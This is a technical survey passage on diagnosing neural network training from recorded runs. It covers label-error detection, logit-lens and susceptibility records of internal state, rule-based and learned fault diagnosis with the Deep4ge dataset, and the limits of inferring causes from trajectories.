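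With two classes, ranking examples by margin gives the same order as ranking them by the confidence score in a data map. With more classes, the margin also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, which confidence doesn't measure. When the label gets 10%, for example, the margin is −2.2 if one other class gets the remaining 90%, which suggests that the label is wrong. The margin is zero if all ten classes get 10%, which suggests that the image is hard to classify.

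Pickler and colleagues also found that most methods do no better when each example is scored by a network that wasn't trained on it. Anyone who already has trajectories from an ordinary run can therefore use them with most methods, without training extra networks.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tests a different kind of realistic error, using 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by simple rules. One rule counts any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. Such a rule repeats the same mistake many times, so a network may learn the mistake as a pattern. The validation data in these tests had no wrong labels, an advantage that many practitioners lack.

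Label errors are much harder to find in specialist images. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked medically trained crowd workers to check a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases covering 114 diagnoses, and estimated that 32% of the labels are wrong. Three detectors had AUROCs of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.58, so two were no better than guessing. The two leading methods with published results on both datasets reached only 0.57 and 0.61 on human labelling errors in CIFAR-10.

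These three detectors don't use trajectories, so the results don't show how AUM or SEI would have performed. The correct answers are also less certain than in an artificial test. Gröger and colleagues report that people agreed less often about wrong labels than about other faults, such as duplicate photographs.

Label errors are also difficult to find in object detection, where labels include a box around each object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), the best F1 score for finding them was 59.3% on a set of street scenes and 43.5% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The simplest method, which ranked possible errors by the detector's confidence, performed best.

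### Precision when errors are rare

A detector that works well on a very noisy dataset can be nearly useless on a clean one. Suppose 1% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 14% of the correct ones. Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of about 14% for SEI on benign prostate tissue, the lowest of their four classes. The detector would flag

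0.90 × 500 = 450 mislabelled images

0.14 × 49,500 = 6,930 correctly labelled images

Of the 7,380 examples the detector flags, 450 are mislabelled, a precision of about 6%. The dataset has 99 correct labels for every wrong one, so most of the flagged examples are false alarms. If half the labels were wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 87%.

Li and colleagues measured their rate with half the labels wrong, but a real detector's cutoff would change with the error rate. A stricter cutoff would usually raise precision but miss more errors. On a fairly clean dataset, it therefore makes sense to inspect the most suspicious images first and stop when new errors become rare, rather than delete every image the detector flags.

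### Whether removing examples improves the model

Pleiss et al. and Jia et al. both removed flagged examples from unaltered datasets and retrained their models. These are the test accuracies in percent. WebVision50 and Clothing100K contain web images with many wrong labels, and the other datasets are mostly clean.

| Dataset | All data | Share removed by AUM | After AUM | After LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
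| WebVision50 | 78.6 | 17.8 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Clothing100K | 64.2 | 16.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 3.0 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 13.0 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.7 | 19.9 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 2.7 | 75.6 | not tested |

Removing examples helped most on the web images. On ImageNet, whose labels were carefully checked, AUM gave no improvement. The LSTM did better than AUM on all five datasets where both have results. But Jia and colleagues apparently reused Pleiss and colleagues' figures for AUM and for training on all the data, since the figures are identical. Some of the LSTM's lead could therefore come from differences in how the two groups trained their networks.

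On CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues also varied how many images they removed. Accuracy was highest near the cutoff set by the fake class, and removing images at random always lowered it. This is good evidence that AUM finds images that reduce the network's accuracy when they are included in training.

Higher accuracy after removing flagged images doesn't prove that their labels were wrong. Removing confusing but correctly labelled images could also raise average accuracy, while making the network worse at recognising similar images after deployment. Comparing accuracy on each class, and on any known rare groups, before and after removal would show whether this happened. Correcting a wrong label avoids the problem because it keeps the image, but someone has to know the correct label. Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert corrects every flagged label perfectly, so their benchmark doesn't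 test whether removal improves a model.

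## Recording layers, units and token predictions

Label-error detectors work from a network's predictions. They can show that the network predicted something else for an example labeled "dog" for 60 epochs, but not which part of the network changed when it started predicting "dog". Other tools track changes in the weights, units or layers.

In an early example, *DeepTracker* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2018) followed a ResNet-50 through 1.2 million updates on ImageNet. Logging everything at every update would have taken several petabytes, so it logged the weights, the gradients and the results for 50,000 validation images every 1,600 updates, which came to about 1 TB. It left out activations because they would have needed far too much disk space.

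DeepTracker finds moments when many images of one class switch between right and wrong together, then lists the filters that changed most at those moments. A filter is a small group of weights that responds to one visual pattern. For the class "gong", the same two filters appeared at two such moments, while the network was doing relatively well on gongs. Liu and colleagues suspected that these filters were important for recognising gongs, but switching both off didn't change accuracy on gongs. The recording could show only that the filters and the class had changed at the same time.

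### Mapping the units of a recurrent network

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has a hidden state with one number per unit, which it updates at every time step of a sequence. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* describes MM-PHATE, a method for plotting how these units change within a sequence and over training. In its main test, an LSTM with 20 units learned to use 600 time steps of recorded brain activity to identify which of eight directions a monkey was reaching in. After 200 epochs, its validation accuracy was 74%.

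Each dot on the map is one unit at one time step in one epoch, so the map shows units where DeepDebugger's shows examples. MM-PHATE builds it in four steps:

1. It lists each unit's activations on a fixed set of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Two units with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 on three examples then have identical lists.
2. It links each unit to units with similar lists at the same time step and epoch. It also links each unit to itself at other time steps and epochs, with strength exp(−d²/ε²), where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a typical distance between near neighbours. A unit that has changed by ε gets a link of strength 0.37, and one that has changed by 2ε gets 0.02.
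3. It treats the links as probabilities for a random walk and calculates where a walk from each dot is likely to be after a set number of steps.
4. It places dots close together if walks from them tend to end in the same places.

The MM-PHATE map kept 62% of each unit's five nearest neighbours among the other units at the same time step, compared with 44% for t-SNE and 29% for UMAP. Chance alone would give about 26%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MM-PHATE because it builds its links from these same neighbours.

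To find phases in training, the researchers measured how widely the 20 units were spread on the map at each time step, which they call intra-step entropy. The spread hardly changed for the first 30 epochs. From epoch 30 to 50, while accuracy was rising, the units drew together at early time steps and spread apart at late ones. The spread then grew at most time steps until about epoch 90, when validation accuracy levelled off and the network began to overfit. After that, it kept growing at early time steps and shrank at late ones.

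### Testing the phases with probes and ablations

The researchers think useful information moved towards the later time steps, while the growing spread at early ones was mostly noise. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the reaching direction from the hidden state at a single time step. On test data, the accuracy of probes on late time steps rose steadily and then held, while the accuracy of probes on early time steps peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then fell.

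A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test use, the researchers also set part of the input to zero without retraining the network. With only the first 350 time steps left, accuracy peaked in mid-training and then declined. With only the last 250, it rose gradually. By about epoch 80 the two accuracies were similar, and both were well below the accuracy on whole sequences. This suggests that the finished network needs both parts, but doesn't support the stronger claim that the late time steps took over. Some of the drop may come from the zeros themselves, since the network wasn't trained on such sequences.

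A third check estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the direction, and it agreed with the probes. This is good evidence that the map reflects something real. The evidence isn't fully independent of the map, though, because the researchers chose time step 350 as the dividing line based on where the map's spread diverged.

The spread can mean different things in different networks. In a second LSTM, which recognised activities such as walking from smartphone sensors, the units moved closer together at late time steps while validation accuracy was improving, but in the monkey network this happened during overfitting. As the researchers shuffled the labels of more classes, which forces a network to memorise, the average spread at the last epoch fell. A programmer can use the map to find when something changed, but needs probes or ablations to find out whether the change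 was good.

### Decoding each layer into a token

In a language model, the units can be translated into something readable. The model keeps a vector of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to the vector h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

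logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

At the last layer, this gives exactly the model's own prediction, and at earlier layers it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

*LensLapse* repeats this at up to 38 checkpoints and shows the top tokens in a grid of layers and text positions. An "acquisition map" colours each cell by the checkpoint where its final answer first appeared.

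One of its prompts is "The capital of Japan is the city of", given to a six-layer Pythia model with 70 million weights. These are the top tokens at the last position, where the model should predict "Tokyo":

| Layer | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| 5 | Japan | Tokyo |
| 4 | the | capital |
| 3 | the | business |
| 2 | the | producing |
| 1 | a | such |

At step 16, the model's predictions were almost uniform. By step 64, five very common tokens, such as the comma and "the", filled 67% of the cells across 16 test prompts. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, and only in the last layer. By the end of training, it was also the top prediction in layer 5.

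The acquisition map gives layer 6 the date 8,000 because "Tokyo" first became the top token at that step. A programmer has to open the cell's full trajectory to see whether it stayed there. "Tokyo" was the top token at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. It lost first place for most of the period from step 12,000 to 56,000, and its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000. Even at the end its probability was only 8.2%, so a token could rank first with a low probability.

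Other facts disappeared and did not return. The same model completed "Water is made of hydrogen and" with "oxygen" at step 8,000 but not at the end of training. A model with 160 million weights ranked "Paris" first as the location of the Eiffel Tower at step 32,000, but only third at the end.

Browser tools often compress weights to 8 bits to save space, but this can change the predicted tokens. When LensLapse tested 8-bit weights, the last layer's top token agreed with the uncompressed model's in 88% of cases at step 8,000, 69% at step 64,000 and 52% at the end of training. A user would have seen apparent drift late in training, much of it caused by compression. LensLapse stores 16-bit weights instead, which gave complete agreement.

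### What a decoded token does not prove

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers store information in the format the last layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the middle layers may organise it very differently. The table therefore can't establish that the model works out "Japan" in layer 5 and turns it into "Tokyo" in layer 6.

Information can therefore be present long before the lens shows it. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) examines Mamba-2, a language model of a different design. At layer 3, a trained classifier identified with 94% accuracy the kind of answer a prompt called for, such as a capital city or a chemical element, while the logit lens printed unrelated fragments such as "dust" and "undle". *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model for tables of data, where a probe could read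 the answer at layer 5 but the lens showed it only around layer 8. So the layer where an answer first becomes visible is not necessarily the layer that computes it.

The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares how often each lens's top token was the correct next token in a 12-layer model. In the fourth layer, the logit lens was right 5.0% of the time and the tuned lens 11.7%. Both reached 39.0% in the last layer. LensLapse doesn't offer the tuned lens yet. One weakness of a trained correction is that it may pick up information that the later layers never use.

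The opposite error is also possible. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first in a middle layer may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

Comparing checkpoints adds another uncertainty because W_U also changes during training. If W_U decodes layer 5's vector as "Japan" at one checkpoint and "Tokyo" at the next, the vector, W_U, or both may have changed.

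To test what a layer does, a programmer has to change its output. For example, they could run the prompt about Japan, replace layer 5's vector at the last position with the one from the same prompt about France, and see whether the answer changes to "Paris". If it does, that vector carries information the model uses to choose the city. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show when the model began to use that information.

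### Maps of susceptibility

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) records how strongly each prediction depends on each part of the model. The model has 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

To measure a head's susceptibility for a token, researchers disturb the head's weights at random many times, favouring disturbances that do little harm to the overall loss. For each disturbance, they record how much the overall loss changes and how much the loss on that token changes compared with the average. The susceptibility is the negative covariance of these two quantities.

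As a simplified example, suppose three disturbances raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Token | Change in its loss | Change compared with average | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.0067 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0 | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | +0.0067 |

Damaging the head hurts predictions of P more than average, so the head seems to help predict P. Wang and colleagues interpret a positive value to mean that the head makes a token harder to predict. But in this simplified version, Q has a positive value even though the head has no effect on it, so that interpretation needs a separate check.

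Each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues calculated them for 260,000 tokens and plotted them with UMAP at four checkpoints. At step 900, the map was long and thin, with different kinds of token mixed together. Position along its length depended mainly on whether the heads as a whole promoted or suppressed a token. This direction accounted for 99% of the variance at step 900 and 95% at the end of training.

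Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the map became thicker as repeated tokens moved to one side. A model can predict a repeated token, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", by looking back at what followed the earlier "the". The timing roughly matches earlier measurements on the same model, which showed that the heads responsible for this, called induction heads, developed mainly in the same period.

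It also showed a new structure, a fin on the side of the map formed by spaces that follow many other spaces, as in indented code. These spaces had separated from the other tokens by step 9,000 and formed the fin later. The further out a token lay on the fin, the more spaces came before it, which suggests that the model learned to keep some count of them. Wang and colleagues haven't found the mechanism. The fin does not appear in the first three principal components, so it accounts for very little of the variance, and UMAP makes it prominent. But the susceptibilities also change with the number of preceding spaces, which is better evidence of counting than the fin's shape.

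Wang and colleagues trained the model four times, with different starting weights and a different order of data. The general shape, the arrangement of token types, the thickening and the fin appeared in all four runs, but the heads behind them differed. Two heads in the second layer handled repetition in the first run, a single different head did so in the second, and another pair did so in the fourth. The fin also developed differently, with the spaces first breaking away from the main body in only two of the runs.

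The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend on one random seed. But all four runs shared a design, a dataset and a tokenizer that produces many separate space tokens, so the fin may not appear in other models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied susceptibilities to a Pythia model with 14 million weights and found 510 clusters of tokens, such as exponents in formulas and left brackets in functions. Half of the clusters matched features that a different method had found in a larger Pythia model, and the tokens still clustered together in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This supports using susceptibilities on larger models, though the evidence is more about what models have learned by the end of training than how they learned it.

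Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether related measures track cause and effect. At all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, they switched off each of its 144 heads and other components in turn to see how much the model needed it to match brackets. They compared this with how steeply the loss rises when the component's weights change. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two had a median correlation of 0.51, but mostly because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. Measures of how steeply the loss rises are therefore more useful for finding when a model changes than which component is responsible.

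Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of sampling supposedly small disturbances, at its standard settings, moved each weight in this model by several times its own size and changed the predictions. Wang and colleagues used the same type of sampler on a much smaller model, where the problem may or may not occur. Anyone who repeats their method should first check that the disturbed models still make nearly the same predictions.

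### What internal records add and what they cost

For the Tokyo prompt, the final probability alone shows when the model gained, lost and regained the answer. The layer readings also show that "Tokyo" became readable one layer earlier by the end of training. This is little help in choosing which training texts to inspect, but it shows where to try first when altering the model. MM-PHATE's map similarly added detail to what the loss curves showed. The curves already revealed overfitting near epoch 90, and the map showed that early and late time steps were changing in different ways.

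In the ResNet-50, two filters in the first layer never changed during training, and the network did equally well without them. Loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed this.

The storage a tool needs depends on how much of the model's internal state it keeps. The table gives the totals for 100,000 tokens at 38 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, with 4 bytes per number. A tool can read this model's state at seven levels, counting the input to the first layer, and each level has a vector of 512 numbers for each token.

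| Recorded for each token | Numbers stored | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 15 MB |
| Top token and its probability at each level | 14 | 213 MB |
| Vector at each level | 3,584 | 54 GB |
| Probability of every possible token at each level | 352,128 | 5.4 TB |

As with the CIFAR-10 recordings, the checkpoints take up less space than the vectors, at 5.4 GB in 16-bit precision.

MM-PHATE needs a lot of memory mainly because it links each unit to itself at every other time step and epoch. For 20 units, 600 time steps and 200 epochs, these links would take more than a terabyte. The researchers used only 100 of the time steps and about 63 of the epochs, which reduces the links to about 3 GB but could hide a brief change.

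Susceptibilities take up little space (16 numbers per token) but require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues drew 400 perturbed versions of the weights for each measurement. If each of the 16 heads needs its own set, one checkpoint requires 6,400 evaluations of every token, compared with one for a loss trajectory. It therefore makes sense to record losses for all examples first, and then compute internal records only for the examples and checkpoints where the losses are unexpected.

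## Diagnosing faults in the training program from recorded runs

A classifier can also fail on good data if the programmer sets the learning rate too high, chooses the wrong loss or activation function, or forgets to rescale the images. Such mistakes affect nearly every example, so ranking examples helps little, as DeepDebugger's list of root causes suggests. They rarely crash the program, which instead runs to the end and produces a poor network. To find them, debugging tools record numbers that describe the whole run: loss, accuracy, gradient sizes, and statistics of the weights and activations.

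### Rules that raise an alarm

*Amazon SageMaker Debugger* (Rauschmayr, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that saves such numbers during training and checks them against rules on a separate machine. When a number crosses a rule's threshold, the tool raises an alarm and can stop the run. One rule divides the size of the largest class by that of the smallest. Another counts units that output zero on every batch and so no longer learn. A programmer can also compare the gradients with the weight updates. Large gradients with small updates suggest the learning rate is too low, and small gradients with large updates suggest it is too high.

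Rauschmayr and colleagues tried the tool on a ResNet-18 that classifies German traffic signs. The tool raised two alarms, one because the loss had stopped falling and one because the classes were unbalanced. Stopping at the alarm cut computing time by more than half. The network reached 90.6% accuracy but confused left with right, and neither alarm revealed the cause. The researchers found it by looking at the misclassified images. The program rotated training images at random, and a large enough rotation turns a left arrow into a right one without changing the label.

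*AUTOTRAINER*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2021), also tries to repair what it finds. It checks for five problems:

| Problem | Sign, with the default threshold |
|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | Gradients shrink towards the input layer, to a size of 0.0001 or less |
| Exploding gradient | Gradients grow towards the input layer by a factor of 70 or more, or overflow |
| Dying ReLU | At least 70% of units have a gradient of zero |
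| Oscillating loss | Swings of 0.03 or more in at least 20% of iterations |
| Slow convergence | Accuracy changes by 0.01 or less per iteration |

The first three also require accuracy to be below a target. When AutoTrainer finds a problem, it changes one part of the program, retrains, and tries the next remedy if the problem remains. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 495 models, of which 262 had problems. It found all 316 problems without a false alarm and repaired 309. Average accuracy in the repaired models rose from 32% to 80%. Tuning may partly explain the perfect detection score, because the researchers chose the thresholds by trying different values on 100 models and don't say whether these were separate from the 495.

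A successful repair also doesn't show what the original mistake was. AutoTrainer's first remedy for slow convergence was to change the optimiser, the method that turns gradients into weight updates, and this fixed 147 of 160 cases. A new optimiser can compensate for a badly chosen learning rate or poor starting weights, so the programmer may never learn which was wrong.

One good run does not show that a program is sound. Zhang and colleagues ran the same script 100 times, and dying ReLU occurred in 80 of the runs. Average accuracy was 11% in those runs and 85% in the other 20.

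### Disagreement between examples in a batch

*Cockpit*, by Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021), measures how much gradients differ between the examples in a batch. Training uses only their average, so a batch whose examples agree can produce the same update as one whose examples pull in opposite directions. One of Cockpit's measurements, the norm test, separates the two cases. For a batch of B examples with gradients g_n and average gradient ḡ, it calculates

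r² = Σ ‖g_n − ḡ‖² / (B(B − 1) ‖ḡ‖²)

Here r is the likely error in the average gradient, relative to its size. Take a network with a single weight and a batch of four:

| Gradients | Average | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| −6, 10, −2, 6 | 2 | 1.83 |

The weight moves by the same amount in both cases, but the second update depends largely on which four examples happened to be in the batch. The researchers who proposed the test enlarged the batch when r exceeded 0.9. Since r is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, the second case would need about 17 examples to bring r down to 0.9. A high r is a sign that the batch is too small, but r also rises when the average gradient approaches zero, as it may near the end of training.

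Cockpit also draws a histogram of all the entries in these gradients, which can reveal a preprocessing mistake. If a programmer forgets to rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, the pictures look the same in an image viewer, but the gradients become much larger. Separate histograms for each layer revealed a poor choice of activation function. With sigmoid units instead of ReLU, several layers had gradients close to zero. The histogram for the whole network hid this because the layers near the output had most of the weights.

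Schneider and colleagues designed Cockpit so that its least computationally demanding set of measurements can run at every step without doubling the training time. But Cockpit doesn't support networks with batch normalisation, such as the standard ResNet-18, because batch normalisation mixes the examples in a batch so that no example has a well-defined gradient of its own.

### Deep4ge: runs with known faults

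Someone has to choose the threshold for every rule, and *DeepFD* (2022) argues that predefined rules cause many false alarms and misses. It instead trains a classifier to diagnose faults from recorded runs, which requires many runs with known faults. Natural failures are hard to use because nobody knows the right diagnosis until someone has fixed the program, and several fixes may work. If researchers insert the fault themselves, they know the right diagnosis and can score any other against it.

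Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, presents a public dataset of 14,227 such runs, described in a July 2026 paper. They come from 59 programs that developers had posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow: 16 feedforward, 13 convolutional and 30 recurrent networks. Jahan repaired each program until it ran, fixed the random seeds, and recorded 4,382 runs of these "correct" versions. The other 9,845 runs are faulty. (The *Deep4ge* (2026) data release from March lists 60 programs instead.)

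To insert a fault, a script parses the program's source code into a syntax tree and changes one element, such as the learning rate. It also adds the code that records the run. Deep4ge has 27 such changes in seven categories. Some come from DeepCrime, a tool whose code changes Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived from studies of real faults. Jahan added others for the network's layers and left out those that alter the training data.

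Changing a program doesn't necessarily make it worse, and runs can differ by chance. *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* cites evidence that identical training runs can differ in accuracy by around 10%. Jahan therefore trained each version 15 times and kept a fault only if the accuracies differed significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation. With 15 runs each, an ordinary significance test requires a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so significance is usually the stricter condition. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a fault that changes accuracy by 1.5 points would just pass.

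Such a fault lowers accuracy on average but is hard to see in a single run. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a run with this fault would have higher accuracy than a randomly chosen correct run about 30% of the time. The filter also removes faults with little effect on accuracy, so Deep4ge can't show whether a tool would find them.

Each run has a record for every epoch, with a median of 50 epochs. The record contains training and validation loss and accuracy, plus 26 features:

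- ten gradient measures, such as the mean, the largest and smallest layer sizes, and flags for vanishing or exploding gradients
- four weight measures, including the number of very large weights and whether the mean has stopped changing
- four activation measures, including dying ReLU and saturation
- four trends, such as the gap between training and validation accuracy
- the learning rate, processor use, and two measures of memory use

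These are all totals or averages for the network. Deep4ge has one trajectory per run and none for individual training examples.

### How well the faults can be diagnosed

Jahan tested the classifier on two tasks, deciding whether a run is faulty and naming the category of a faulty run. The test programs never appeared in the training data. One version of the classifier, a random forest, used only data from the last epoch. Another used six summaries of each quantity over the whole run, such as its mean and slope. The scores below include the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class.

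| Task | Measure | Guessing | Last epoch | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | MCC | 0 | 0.150 | 0.227 |
| Detection | Balanced accuracy | 50% | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Diagnosis | MCC | 0 | 0.346 | 0.401 |
| Diagnosis | Balanced accuracy | 14% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The whole run is more informative than its last epoch, but detection is still poor. Detection has an F1 score of 0.825, but 69% of the runs are faulty, so labeling every run faulty would score 0.818. Diagnosis is clearly better than guessing, though it has an advantage because the classifier is given only runs known to be faulty.

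Success varied widely between categories:

| Category | Faulty runs | Example of a change | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1,985 | Bad initial values | 0.700 |
| Hyperparameters | 2,571 | Bad learning rate | 0.523 |
| Loss | 2,148 | Wrong loss function | 0.520 |
| Regularisation | 254 | Dropout set to 1.0 | 0.462 |
| Layers | 1,335 | Wrong filter size | 0.384 |
| Optimiser | 1,240 | Different optimiser | 0.075 |
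| Activation | 312 | ReLU removed | 0.000 |

The classifier often mistook activation faults for optimiser faults, which is surprising because the median loss curve for activation faults stands out clearly and doesn't converge in the first 18 epochs. A distinctive median curve is evidently not enough to diagnose a single run of an unfamiliar program. The classifier may have made these mistakes partly because 288 of the 312 runs come from recurrent networks and none from convolutional ones, so it had little variety to learn from.

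When the classifier used data from only a single epoch, choosing a later epoch didn't help much. Its MCC stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 for every epoch tested, from the 1st to the 50th. Better results required data on how the values changed over time.

### Recognising the program instead of the fault

Testing on new programs matters because diagnosis can be much less accurate on them. A related study, *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, June 2026), used 5,542 runs with inserted faults from 38 programs. With four categories, balanced accuracy was 46.9% when runs of the same program appeared in both the training and test data. On unseen programs it was 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

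This happens because each program's recordings are distinctive. Using the first five epochs, a classifier identified which of the 38 programs had produced a run 62% of the time, against 2.6% by chance. If most of a program's runs have the same kind of fault, a classifier can often diagnose them correctly by identifying the program and predicting its most common fault. To test this, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, so that they no longer matched the individual runs. With six fault categories, accuracy fell only from 47% to 41%.

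Extreme failures were much easier to recognise in a new program than the mistake that caused a moderately bad result. The loss exceeded a million in 219 runs, and in 211 of them it did so in the first recorded epoch. Adding measures of curvature, which describe how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, raised the AUROC for detecting these runs in unseen programs from 0.918 to 0.977. The confidence intervals overlap, so the benefit of curvature is uncertain, but even the lower score is good.

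### From inserted faults to natural ones

Researchers insert faults into programs that someone has already repaired, and they choose the types of fault from a list. Natural mistakes may be subtler or missing from the list. The repaired programs may also have faults of their own. Jahan checked that Deep4ge's correct versions ran and trained, but not that they did what their programmers intended.

*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a tool called DEFault, trained on Deep4ge's data, on 52 real programs with natural faults. DEFault detected about 94% of the faults and found the root cause of about 63%. These results are encouraging, but the detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, since a tool that called every program faulty would detect 100%.

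Collections of "real" faults also need checking. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined 490 faults from five collections and found 305 suitable for the study. Only 47 of those (15.4%) had realistic data and matched the original report in code, fix and data. In one case, a developer's network could not predict negative values. The benchmark's creators didn't have the original data, so they trained on the list of correct answers from the developer's post, arranged in eight columns. Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49, using looser rules on data for one type.

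They also found that a single benchmark fault can combine several changes, whereas DeepCrime makes one at a time. Each Deep4ge run likewise has one change and one label. If a program has both the wrong loss function and too high a learning rate, a classifier trained on Deep4ge can report only one of the two faults. The high learning rate might also make the loss explode before the wrong loss function has any visible effect.

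### Crossing two faults in one design

Researchers can study how two faults combine by varying each independently and training with every pairing. *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* (Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski, June 2026) is a study plan, without results, that proposes this design for two faults in the data. The networks would predict which parts of a program contain bugs. One fault is class imbalance, where buggy parts are much rarer than sound ones, and the other is class overlap, where buggy and sound parts look alike.

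Each fault has three levels, which gives nine combinations:

| | No added overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes equal | Reference | Overlap only | Overlap only |
| 3 to 1 | Imbalance only | Both | Both |
| 5 to 1 | Imbalance only | Both | Both |

To add overlap, Dapaah and colleagues would take the quarter of each class closest to the other class and move half or all of those examples 80% of the way towards their nearest neighbour in the other class. They acknowledge that this may partly act like label noise, because the labels stay the same.

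Changing one fault can change the other. For instance, removing buggy examples to create imbalance alters which examples are neighbours. The plan is therefore to remeasure both faults after every change and flag any case where the fault meant to stay constant shifts by 0.1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each recorded quantity, such as gradient size in the first layer, they would calculate how far it moves from the reference in standard deviations, d. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

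δ = d_both − (d_imbalance + d_overlap)

Suppose imbalance alone raises the gradient size by 0.8, overlap alone raises it by 0.6, and both together raise it by 2.1. Then δ, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is 0.7. This is above the plan's threshold of 0.5, so adding the separate effects doesn't predict the joint one. If the joint effect were only 0.1, one fault would be masking the other, and a tool trained on single faults could miss both. To count as a pattern, an effect must also have the same direction in at least four of five training runs and in 70% of the datasets.

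The same design would work for faults in code, but the number of runs grows quickly as faults are combined. Deep4ge's 27 changes form 351 pairs. Training every pair 15 times on all 59 programs would take about 310,000 runs, 22 times as many as the dataset has now, and would still leave out combinations of three changes.

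## Inferring causes from trajectories

A programmer with an ordinary failed run has to infer the cause from the recordings, whereas in runs with inserted faults it is known in advance. Yang and colleagues say DVI helps with this because its animations show what they call "spatio-temporal causality", meaning how gradient descent and the choice of training data reshape the representations and class regions from one epoch to the next.

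Gradient descent moves the dots, but each epoch contains hundreds of updates, and the animation shows only their combined result. It therefore can't show which examples moved a given dot.

One of DVI's case studies compares methods for choosing which images a person should label next. On DVI's map, the images chosen by core-set were spread throughout, while those chosen by LL4AL were near the boundaries. This confirms that the methods choose the kind of image their designers intended, but Yang and colleagues conclude that it also confirms the effectiveness of both. Testing whether those images improve the classifier would require training on them and comparing the result with training on randomly chosen images.

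When a dot moves from the cats to the dogs late in training, a programmer might draw any of these conclusions:

- **The example moved.** The recorded representations can confirm this, once the programmer has ruled out false movement in the projection.
- **Examples that move like this are often faulty.** To check, the programmer can inspect a sample of them and count the faults.
- **Changing this example would change the failure.** The direct test is to train networks with and without the change.

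Evidence for one of these conclusions may give little support to the next. A detector could find 20 mislabelled cats with no false alarms, yet correcting their labels might not stop the network from confusing cats with dogs. In DVI's study of wrong labels, Yang and colleagues had changed the labels themselves, so it is reasonable to think the wrong labels caused the late movement they saw. Other examples that move late may still have correct labels.

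### One trajectory with four possible causes

A hypothetical photograph labelled "dog" has a margin that starts at −3 and rises by 0.02 per epoch, so the network begins to classify it as a dog after 150 epochs. In a simple model, the rise per epoch is the learning rate times the net push on the margin. The photograph's own updates push the margin up, and updates from other examples can push it up or down.

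| Cause of late learning | Learning rate | Own push | Push from helpful examples | Push from opposing examples | Rise per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label: the photograph shows a cat | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Rarity: it is the only hairless dog | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Interference: it shows a dog on a sofa, and most sofa pictures show cats | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
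| Learning rate too low | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Although the four trajectories are identical, the programmer should correct the label in the first case, add photographs of hairless dogs in the second, add photographs of dogs on sofas in the third, and raise the learning rate in the fourth. In real training, the pushes change over time, but a trajectory still records only their total.

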